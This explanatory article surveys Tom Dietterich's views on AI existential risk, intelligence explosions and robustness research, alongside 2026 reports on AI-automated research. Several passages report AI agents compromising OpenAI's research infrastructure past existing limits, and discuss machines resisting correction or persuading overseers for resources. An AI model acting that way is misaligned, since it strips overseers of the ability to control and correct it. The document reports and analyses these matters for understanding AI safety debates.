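# Tom Dietterich's skepticism about existential risk from AI

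## Who is Tom Dietterich, and what did he first say about existential risk?

Thomas G. Dietterich, born in Massachusetts in 1954, is an American computer scientist and one of the pioneers of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data instead of following hand-written rules. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1984 and taught at Oregon State University until he retired in 2016. He is now professor emeritus there. He is best known for helping invent a way to sort items into many categories using yes/no questions, with enough redundancy that a few wrong answers don't change the result, and for developing MAXQ, a method that splits a long task into subtasks for a program to learn. From 2014 to 2016 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, so he had to speak for the field when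 outsiders were beginning to ask whether AI might kill everyone. He also chairs the computer science section of arXiv, the online repository where researchers post papers before journals publish them. In May 2026, 404 Media reported that he had announced the site would ban authors for a year if they submitted obviously AI-generated work.

Dietterich and his critics often use four terms. An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. Loss of control doesn't require a superintelligence, since an ordinary bug can cause it, and much of Dietterich's position depends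 on this.

### Why people were asking about extinction

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control a machine much smarter than themselves, so its builders would have to give it the right values beforehand. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and described AI as "potentially more dangerous than nukes", in a post that the website TRANSCEND reproduced. In October Musk said that "we are summoning the demon", and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Both remarks appear in City AM's *There is nothing to fear from the rise of artificial intelligence*. Bill Gates soon said he was concerned too.

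In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a 2015 video from Communications of the ACM, Dietterich recalled that AI researchers had spent years hearing that computers were stupid and that their own work would never succeed. Suddenly they were hearing that computers were "getting too smart". Dietterich had already discussed the social risks of AI with the charity evaluator GiveWell, which published a record of the exchange as *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*.

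Reporters now wanted an academic's view, and Dietterich often gave his. Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015) lists more than a dozen outlets that interviewed or mentioned him that year. On a public radio program in July 2015, the host began to ask what would happen if AI one day ran the world and did not recognize love. Dietterich interrupted to say, "We will not let AI run the world." His answer was about what people will choose, so it does little to reassure a listener who fears that people won't have a choice.

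### Two versions of one article

His most considered early statement is an article he wrote with Eric Horvitz, a former AAAI president who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond. It has two versions, nine months apart, which differ on existential risk.

The first, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on January 26, 2015, during AAAI's winter meeting, on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research. Dietterich and Horvitz noted that some commentators feared "superintelligent" systems would threaten human survival, and said that new technologies naturally "generate new anxieties". They then described three risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, in which a machine carries out a command literally and misses what the person meant. Their example was a self-driving car that is told to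 reach the airport as quickly as possible, so it drives at 300 mph and runs over pedestrians. They classed out-of-control superintelligence as the same kind of problem because, they argued, humans had failed to instruct the system correctly in all such cases. They wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

*Rise of Concerns About AI*, the second version, appeared in the October 2015 issue of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. Much of the text is the same, but the car's speed is reduced to 125 mph, the list of risks grows from three to five, and the science fiction line is removed. Dietterich and Horvitz now wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control, however it might happen, "even if" they judged the risks "very small and far in the future".

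Strictly read, "even if" doesn't commit the two men to the view that the risks are very small. But elsewhere in the article they wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of what computation can do, so it is fair to take "very small and far in the future" as roughly their own estimate. They also put the near-term dangers first, introducing them with the words "more importantly".

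Near the end, they went beyond politeness and called for deeper study of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to "even temporary losses of control". If such study found a significant risk, they said, the field would have to develop and adopt safety practices against it. They cited Bostrom's book. They also described how disaster could come without superintelligence, from an autonomous system that had access to weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesize biological molecules and ran without careful human oversight. They wrote that such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

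The two men's estimate of the danger probably hadn't changed much between January and October, since "science fiction" and "very small and far in the future" are similar judgments. But they had changed their minds about what should follow from it. In January they called for research on the three risks on their list, and mentioned superintelligence only as a case of bad instructions. In October they treated loss of control as a research subject in its own right, which should be studied even if the risk was low. They didn't explain the change in the article, and it may be partly due to the move from a blog post to a professional magazine.

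Readers have sometimes attributed to Dietterich and Horvitz things they did not write. *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, a summary for Microsoft (Linn, 2015), listed fear itself as another risk to consider, but the two had only asked computer scientists to keep an open channel with the public. The more soothing headlines of January 2015 also drew heavily on remarks by Horvitz alone, which are not evidence of what Dietterich thought. Horvitz said in a video interview that humans would not "lose control of certain kinds of intelligences", according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'*.

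### The open letter, Musk's gift and the grant

Two weeks before the science fiction line appeared, Dietterich had signed an open letter on AI safety organized by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks and that he would criticize in 2023. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's center for the study of existential risk, is dated January 11 and names him among the signatories. AAAI's magazine later printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and listed the earliest signatories in the order they signed. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was first, Dietterich second and Horvitz third.

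Dietterich's signature shows that he wanted safety research and was willing to call for it publicly early on, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was. The signatories asked for more research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and the letter itself doesn't contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". They included both Bostrom and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who later became one of the loudest critics of extinction talk.

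Musk took the letter as a sign that the leading researchers agreed with him, and within days gave FLI $10 million for research (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). Dietterich welcomed the money in a statement that Oregon State released on March 24 (Stauth, 2015, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*). He said that the risks of AI were finally getting "some long-overdue attention" and called the attention and the funding "a very important step". He also said that the biggest risk was that the algorithms "may not always work", and pointed out that computers beat people at chess but can still make a wrong move. He suggested starting the research with AI-assisted cyberattacks.

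The statement contains a second remark about science fiction. In Stauth's paraphrase, Dietterich considered machines "becoming self-aware and trying to exterminate humans" more fiction than fact. This is narrower than the January line, and it misses the serious version of the worry. Bostrom argues that a very capable machine with a badly specified goal could threaten humanity even without self-awareness or malice. That is much closer to the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, which Dietterich and Horvitz did take seriously.

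In July FLI announced the first awards, about $7 million for 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants, and Dietterich's team was among them. FLI's page on the project, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), lists a $200,000 grant for "learning and acting safely in the presence of unknown unknowns", meaning aspects of the world that a system's designers never anticipated. By comparison, Bostrom's proposed research center was to receive $1.5 million.

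A standard AI system picks the action with the best expected result according to its model of the world, and if the model leaves something out, the choice can be disastrous. For the project, Dietterich proposed a system that would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, allowing for what its model might be missing, and then choose the best of those left. It would ask humans for help when a situation was beyond its abilities.

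Early results gave him reason to think the problem was real. His team trained a standard classifier on certain categories of object and then showed it objects from other categories. As the amount of training data grew, the classifier assigned these unfamiliar objects to the categories it had been trained on with very high confidence. The team later built a method that gives every object an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. A self-driving car might respond to the alarm by slowing down and pulling over. Given a sample of unlabeled data and an estimate of how much of it is unfamiliar, the method can choose a threshold that, with high probability, catches a target share of the unfamiliar objects, such as 99%. The guarantee holds only if the estimate is not too low. This is research on robustness, a system's ability to keep working safely when conditions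 differ from those it was built for, and it does not depend on whether superintelligence ever arrives.

He did, however, accept that people could lose control of AI. In a July statement to Etopia News (2015), he welcomed the FLI grants on AAAI's behalf and objected to press coverage that presented growing capability as the main way this would happen. There were "certainly scenarios where this could be true", he said, and some of the FLI projects would explore them. But he noted that anyone who has programmed a computer has lost control of it because of a bug, and that the programmer can usually press control-C or reboot. He also raised a concern that few others were raising at the time, that as engineers harden computers against attackers, they may also make them harder for their owners to shut down.

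### The LessWrong dispute

The January article had meanwhile started an argument on LessWrong, a forum used by many people concerned about superintelligence. A poster accused Dietterich and Horvitz of downplaying existential risk. After complaints, the poster replaced the post's original title, now lost, with *(misleading title removed)*.

The poster made two main objections. The first was that getting machines to understand intentions was still an unsolved problem, even if it was "not a new problem", as Dietterich and Horvitz had said. Their remedy was a machine that knows what people would consider reasonable and notices when it has misunderstood its own situation, and nobody in 2015 knew how to build one. The second objection, which the poster considered more serious, was that Dietterich and Horvitz had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control a different and harder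 kind of problem. The poster suspected the unstated reason was that they did not believe superintelligence would ever happen and pictured an endless series of slightly better Siris.

A commenter whom others called jsteinhardt replied that the quotation stopped in the middle of a paragraph. Directly after the science fiction line, Dietterich and Horvitz had written that "we still have a great deal of work to do", and then asked industry, governments and philanthropists to support research on the risks. Another commenter pointed out that both men's names were near the top of the FLI letter. The poster added the missing passages but still maintained that the two men had written the line and that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence.

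The defenders were right that Dietterich and Horvitz had not dismissed AI safety. The restored paragraph, the letter and the welcome for Musk's money all support this. But the poster read the January text better on superintelligence. The restored sentences concern programming errors, cyberattacks and misunderstood commands, and grouping superintelligence with a speeding car does not answer the argument that a much smarter machine would be harder to correct once it had gone wrong. The October version partly answered this complaint by making loss of control a subject for research, but it did not address the argument itself.

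The claim that nobody in the mainstream was working on the problem was becoming outdated by July. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists projects at Oxford and Berkeley on learning human preferences, and one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit outside the universities, on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Dietterich had publicly welcomed the whole round of grants.

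His statements that summer don't support the unstated reason. He told Etopia News that intelligence has many dimensions, that machines already outperform people on some, and that he expected them to surpass people on many more, "but perhaps not in all".

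## Why did he doubt that AI would improve itself out of control?

In April 2014, Dietterich told GiveWell that he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely. He didn't rule it out, but he noted that many writings on AI take it as a premise. GiveWell's staff wrote up the conversation, so the wording is theirs.

The idea that AI could improve itself out of control dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work "could design even better machines", as Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and those could design still better ones.

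Dietterich doubted that AI would improve itself exponentially partly because the learning systems he had worked on soon had to stop. In the 2000s he worked on CALO, a digital assistant funded by the US military's research agency. It could run for only about a week before it filled its disk drives. According to GiveWell, he said that his own learning systems also halted after learning a small amount, and that very few people were studying how a machine should forget.

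That was a fair description of the systems of 2014, but it is a weak argument against an intelligence explosion because it concerns a single program that keeps learning until its memory is full. Good's machine designs a different machine, which can start with empty memory. Dietterich's essay from the following January, which is all about successors, doesn't mention memory.

His other reason was that there might be no strong economic incentive to build a general AI. He saw a lot of value in automating what machines do better than people, but much less in automating what people already do well. He also thought autonomy had limited economic value. He considered it useful when a decision has to be fast, but thought a factory robot with fixed goals is more efficient than one that makes its own decisions.

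This has aged badly. People who do a job well are expensive, and a company can copy software as often as it likes. AI research is a good test, since it is slow, skilled work that people already did well. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November 18 report on how the company uses AI in its own research, OpenAI surveyed 101 people about AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions by themselves to complete a task. Asked to imagine the choice, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to have the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, reportedly said that AI able to do AI research was the company's top priority, ahead of models that sell. (The remark is second-hand, from a social media post reproduced in the introduction to Naam's *Where’s the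 “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).)

### Four steps to an explosion

Dietterich worked out his position more carefully in January 2015, when the website Edge asked nearly 200 scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, began by making fun of the comparison with nuclear chain reactions. People talked, he wrote, as if AI researchers were working with "Smartonium", and enough of it in one place would go off. He argued that an explosion "will not happen by accident". Somebody would have to build a particular kind of system, one that repeats four steps:

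1. It runs experiments on the world, because otherwise it could not get past what humans already know. Dietterich considered this clearly feasible, since a few automated scientists already existed.
2. Through the experiments it finds new "simplifying structures", regularities that turn a hopelessly long calculation into a manageable one. He thought few computer scientists would claim that their field had run out of these.
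3. It designs and builds new computing devices and algorithms that use those structures. This was feasible too, as researchers had already automated some algorithm design.
4. It gives autonomy and resources to the things it has built, so that they can run experiments and produce "offspring" of their own. He knew of no system that had done this.

Dietterich thought only the last step was dangerous, when someone lets the machine's creations operate on their own. Until then, a machine that experiments, discovers and designs is just a very useful scientific instrument. He expected nearly all of its creations to fail, as nearly all new software fails the first time. But with enough attempts, he wrote, "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion".

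He wrote this in the same month that he and Horvitz published their blog post with the line about science fiction. The two statements are compatible, since an intelligence explosion need not end in doomsday, but anyone who read only the blog post would have thought him more dismissive than he was.

His remedy was to limit the resources that an automated designer can give to its designs. Some people had objected that a "devious" system could persuade the people in charge of it to provide more. Dietterich replied that this made for great science fiction, but that in practice such limits are "easy", and engineers impose them every day when they test new devices.

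### The complexity argument

Dietterich's technical reason for doubt was the need for simplifying structures. He wrote that virtually all the interesting reasoning problems, such as finding the best strategy in a game, proving a theorem or inferring the structure of a molecule, are NP-hard. Under standard assumptions in computer science, the time needed to find exact solutions to the hardest cases of such a problem grows exponentially with the problem's size.

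Suppose, using invented numbers that are not Dietterich's, that a problem of size n takes 2^n operations and a computer can perform 2^50 of them, so it can solve problems up to size 50. Since 2^10 is about 1,000, a computer 1,000 times faster could solve problems up to about size 60, and another thousandfold speedup would raise the limit to about 70. A machine that used all its intelligence to build faster machines would therefore be able to solve only slightly larger problems.

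Suppose instead that somebody discovers a structure in the problem that cuts the number of steps to 1.1^n. In the same number of steps as before, the original slow computer can now handle problems up to about size 363, which is 7.3 times the previous limit (log 2 divided by log 1.1). The number of steps still grows exponentially, so handling much larger problems takes another discovery. This is why Dietterich said that an explosion requires a system to find such structures repeatedly.

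Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, made a similar point in the same collection. He wrote that some problems are "completely resistant to intelligence" because no amount of cleverness can supply enough computing power, according to excerpts in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a selection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

By October 2015, *Rise of Concerns About AI* had reduced the argument to a single clause saying that an explosion runs counter to current understandings. Dietterich and Horvitz admitted there that no formal work had explored the possibility deeply, and that self-design might still bring "significant jumps in competencies". The paper omits the earlier essay's most useful point, that an explosion can be consistent with complexity theory if the discoveries continue.

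Complexity theory doesn't rule out very much, because its limits concern exact answers to the worst cases. Airlines schedule their crews every day, although crew scheduling is NP-hard, because real cases have structure and a good answer is enough. The same limits apply to human brains, and nothing in the theory implies that people are close to them. Computers overtook the best chess players without searching every possible game. So people could build a superintelligence even if every NP-hard problem stayed as hard as it is now. The argument has more force against growth that never slows down, but a system could become dangerous without endless growth if it became much more capable than the people in charge of it.

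In the essay, Dietterich also made an exception that has turned out to matter a great deal. He allowed that mathematics and parts of physics can advance through reasoning alone. Algorithm design is largely mathematics, so a system could make some of the discoveries an intelligence explosion needs without running experiments.

### What AI could do by late 2026

In the autumn of 2026 AI did that. Computers multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, all the time, and the obvious way to multiply two n-by-n grids takes about n^3 operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 further work had reduced it to about n^2.371. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that n^2.25 is enough. Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that human researchers soon re-proved this result by other routes.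 Shpilka wrote out a concrete method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can beat the exponent 2.25, and reported that it had formalized the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

In 2015 Dietterich observed that most recent advances in AI came from reproducing human knowledge, not from extending it. That is plainly no longer true, because the October result is a new simplifying structure that a machine found.

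It's a modest one for his argument, though. Matrix multiplication was never one of the exponentially hard problems. For 10,000 by 10,000 matrices, going from n^2.371 to n^2.25 would cut the number of operations by a factor of about three if constant factors were equal. Maier writes that the result would not change practical computing, because it concerns how operation counts grow as matrices get larger. The November proof even supports Dietterich a little. He had written that one might hope the shortcuts had run out, and OpenAI's result is that none remain for this exponent.

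Discoveries about how to train AI, however, mostly do need experiments. Dietterich's examples of experiments were the Large Hadron Collider and engineers' prototypes, which are slow and expensive. But an experiment on an AI system is a computer program, and an agent can write and start one by itself. In an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI said that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August. Its computing power had also grown, and it wrote that computing power may become a more important limit if other bottlenecks shrink.

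The biggest change since 2015 is in the use of AI for design. Dietterich could write then that people applied virtually no AI systems to designing new algorithms and devices. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents worked without human intervention to complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them in October, up from 23% in March, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. On research tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task. The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

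People still supplied most of the ideas. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgment and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in 2026. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

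Anthropic similarly reported that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The Rundown AI gives the February figure as under 1%. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

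### Is the loop speeding up?

This becomes an explosion only if better AI makes AI improve faster. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied this at Anthropic for 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

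People read this very differently. Salvaggio stresses that Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before a stock market listing in which it sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR itself, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

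The best case for Dietterich's side comes from Ramez Naam, a futurist who expects AI to progress very quickly. In September 2026 Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a much simpler model than Naam's, if every gain in AI brings a further gain one fifth as large, and so on, the total settles at 1.25 times the first gain. If each gain brings another at least as large, the total grows without limit. Naam supported his calculation partly by writing that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's estimate, published less than six weeks later, weakens that support but doesn't refute the calculation, because research can go twice as fast without the loop sustaining itself.

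Much of the disagreement is about Dietterich's second step, whether the discoveries keep coming. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 conversation, Patel (2026) asked two researchers how likely an intelligence explosion was before 2029, meaning one that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind said about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said over 50%. They differ mainly over whether AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power could keep finding more efficient ways to use it through many rounds before the gains run out. Erdil is the more skeptical of the two, but even his estimate of a one-in-five chance within about two years is much higher and nearer than "very small and far in the future".

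### Autonomy, resources and competition

Dietterich thought people would prevent runaway self-improvement by not giving resources to AI systems they didn't understand. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Some agents start other agents and give them part of the work.

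This is still short of the step he feared, because an agent that starts another agent is using a model that people have already trained, not releasing a new design of its own. OpenAI also wrote in September that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, so each new generation still needs human approval. But the company aims to have an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028, and it admitted that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement. Dietterich was right that nobody would build such a system by accident, but companies are trying to build one.

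An incident in July 2026 gave mixed evidence for his claim that resources are easy to limit. OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then brought it back with heavy restrictions, and for two weeks it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. So a company can still cut off its AI systems when it wants to. But OpenAI did so after the agents had got past the existing limits, and its account doesn't mention any devious persuasion, the only way around such limits that Dietterich had considered. By 2026 he was himself saying that some AI systems could become impossible to stop.

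In August OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on Astra, and the following week the model's share of the chips in that kind of training fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the restrictions hardly reduced the total amount of training.

Limits also depend on people wanting to keep them, and Dietterich says little about that in his essay. Joscha Bach, another contributor to the Edge collection, wrote in 2015 that once general AI was feasible, every large company and government would be forced to build and use it "or be threatened with extinction" (quoted in MIRI's selection). By August 2026, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research, as Booth reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026).

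Some leaders of AI companies would like AI development to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said so in September and called for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if AI developers coordinated on their pace, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged. These calls for rules and coordination suggest that individual companies do not find it easy to hold back alone.

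In 2015, Dietterich considered regulating research on machines that design algorithms and computing devices. He observed that people had proposed similar regulations for synthetic biology but nobody had adopted any. He set the idea aside because such rules would be hard to enforce, and trusted limits on resources instead. An engineer can set a limit on a test machine, but getting a rival company to set the same limit is also an enforcement problem, and he didn't discuss it.

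## Which dangers did he put first, and what did he propose?

In October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz wanted computer scientists to study loss of control, but they wanted most of the effort to go into nearer risks. These were growing because people had begun to let computers make high-stakes decisions. *Rise of Concerns About AI* lists five classes of them:

1. Bugs in AI software. In the Communications of the ACM video, Dietterich said it is one thing for Siri to give the wrong start time for a movie and "something completely different" if a surgical robot kills the patient.
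2. Cyberattacks. An attacker could alter the data a system learns from, or the settings that determine how it trades one goal off against another.
3. Instructions that a machine follows too literally, which is the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem of the speeding car.
4. Handovers between people and machines. Airline accidents have happened when pilots took over from an autopilot and misunderstood the situation, because someone who hasn't been watching closely lacks a detailed picture of it.
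5. Economic effects. Dietterich and Horvitz thought automation was probably one reason why median wages had fallen behind economic output per person. In the video Dietterich also asked whether a tiny part of the population would control the systems and take all the profit.

The Sorcerer's Apprentice problem overlaps with what others call the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. In October, as in January, Dietterich and Horvitz connected it with superintelligence, and wrote that many "dystopian scenarios of out-of-control superintelligences are variations on this theme". As part of the remedy, they wanted a machine to know when to stop and "ask for directions", and to always be open to feedback. That works only if the machine accepts the feedback, and a very capable one might resist because correction would interfere with its current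 goal.

Dietterich had also considered deliberate misuse of AI. According to GiveWell, in April 2014 he called AI-enabled crime an important short-term risk. He said intelligent malware that mutates over time had not yet appeared but was feasible, and that the people who would release it probably wouldn't care how far the damage spread. He described malware that could imitate users on banking websites, and bots that could spread false stories on social networks to cause panic and move stock prices. None of this requires superintelligence, and he thought automated insider trading might already be happening.

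He didn't think AI researchers should judge such dangers alone. He pointed out that the developers of jet propulsion may not have been the best people to ask whether others would use it to build bombers or to break the land speed record.

### Systems that know their limits

In 2014, Dietterich was researching what he called "competence modeling", or giving a machine a model of what it can and can't do. A flying robot, for example, should foresee situations that are too complex for it and avoid them. He also told GiveWell about "mixed autonomy" systems, which act by themselves but consult a person on difficult decisions. The main challenge is getting the machine to recognize that a decision is difficult.

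He set out a broader program in his February 2016 AAAI presidential address, published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017). *Steps* distinguishes "known unknowns", which a system's model includes as uncertain, from the "unknown unknowns" of his FLI project, which the model omits. For example, a medical program may be unsure which of its listed diseases a patient has, but a new disease isn't on the list. Dietterich argued that nobody can eliminate the unknown unknowns. Engineers can list many conditions for a car to start, such as fuel and a charged battery, but they won't think to add that there must be no potato in the tailpipe. He also argued that a model of everything would need an impossible amount of training data.

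One of Dietterich's suggestions for handling known unknowns was caution. Most planning systems choose the actions with the best average result. A cautious system instead maximizes the average of the worst 10% of possible results. In his example, this raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up some very good outcomes.

He cited a 2015 proof by Yinlam Chow and colleagues that this kind of plan is also the best one against an imaginary adversary who tampers with the probabilities in the system's model. The proof requires that the adversary's changes along any sequence of events multiply to less than 10. In general, the limit is 1/α for a system that looks at the worst fraction α of results. So a system that plans for bad luck is also partly protected against errors in its own model.

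Unknown unknowns are harder, as his team at Oregon State had found when it trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 groups. The system did well on test images, but a net dragged through a real stream also collects leaves, twigs and other species, and the system had to assign each of these to one of the 54 groups. The team then let it abstain when its confidence was low. At the setting where the two error rates were equal, it rejected more than 20% of the insects from the 54 groups and accepted more than 20% of the other objects.

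A separate anomaly detector did better in a test on letters of the alphabet. It was trained only on A and B and had to flag any other letter. But to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. A self-driving car with that false alarm rate would be useless, so his team's later work on setting the alarm threshold mattered.

The team next planned to apply the method to machines that act. Such a machine would use a learned model to look several steps ahead. If it foresaw a situation that its detector rated as alien, it would take a safety action and ask for human help. Dietterich told Kumar that "removing energy from the system" is generally a good idea, but that there is no universal safe action. For example, braking hard on an icy road can cause a crash.

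### How well did image classifiers cope with bad images?

Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley, and Dietterich ran the most influential experiment of this program. For *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), they took the validation pictures from ImageNet, a standard test in which software sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and damaged them in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog, pixelation and camera noise, each at five levels of severity. FLI paid for some of the work.

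They compared each classifier with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. For each type of damage, they added up a classifier's error rates at the five severities and divided the total by AlexNet's. The average over all 15 types is the classifier's corruption error, and AlexNet's is 100% by definition. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each classifier's error rate on clean pictures, so it compares how much the damage raises their error rates.

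The difference is easier to see with round numbers. Suppose damage raises AlexNet's error rate from 44% to 80%, and a newer network's from 24% to 62%. The newer network has a corruption error of 62/80, or about 78%, which looks like progress. But it lost 38 percentage points and AlexNet lost only 36, so its relative corruption error is about 106%. The real results for ResNet-50, a widely used network of the time, were very similar:

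| Network | Errors on clean pictures | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet, classifiers had become much more accurate but hardly any more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman", relying on other researchers' experiments for the comparison with people. They also found that small changes could alter a classifier's answer even when the image was not damaged. ResNet-18 changed its answer 15.6% of the time when a picture grew or shrank slightly from one frame to the next. But larger networks, such as ResNeXt-101, did better.

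Those numbers are now out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that an image model from Meta was the most robust on this benchmark among the models compared. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, pointed out that a high score now means much less, because modern models learn from huge collections of web images that already include blurred and badly compressed ones. So they invented six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 models and 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best people overall, although people still did better on the most severe version of one distortion. "Subhuman" therefore no longer describes the best models on this kind of task, even when the damage is probably new to them.

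Newer systems that answer questions about images can also fail in unexpected ways. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 fairly small open models. On one set of questions, severe darkening reduced accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average, but a mild frosted-glass blur reduced it by about 8. Some distortions that stretched or resampled the image reduced accuracy by up to 34 points. An operator therefore can't tell from how bad an image looks whether the model will fail, which makes the self-monitoring Dietterich wanted more useful.

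### Learning from aircraft carriers

Even a machine that asks for help needs someone competent to answer. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich argued that people should judge the safety of an AI system together with the organization that uses it. He started from Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which argued that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in reaction, researchers led by Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They looked at nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, and described five habits. Dietterich asked what each would require of AI:

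| Habit | What people do | What the AI system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study every failure and near miss, and treat a lack of failures as a sign of poor vigilance | Monitor itself, the human team and the surroundings for anomalies and side effects |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different training and challenge each other's explanations | Combine several different models, so that one model's error does less harm |
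| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group that always knows what is happening and checks for unexplained behavior | Have a structure that operators can understand and behavior they can predict |
| Commitment to resilience | Practice improvising together when something surprising happens | Make new plans with people as events unfold, instead of following a fixed policy |
| Under-specified structures | Let anyone halt operations, and spread reports of problems throughout the organization | Model its own expertise and each operator's, and send problems to the right person |

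Dietterich also drew a lesson from police in South Wales, who used face recognition at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants. The system also produced 2,451 false alarms, about 91% of all alarms. Dietterich thought an organization could manage this if staff checked every alarm carefully. But an officer wearing a camera that recognizes faces can't stop to check while confronting someone who may be armed, and a false alarm there could be deadly. He concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability.

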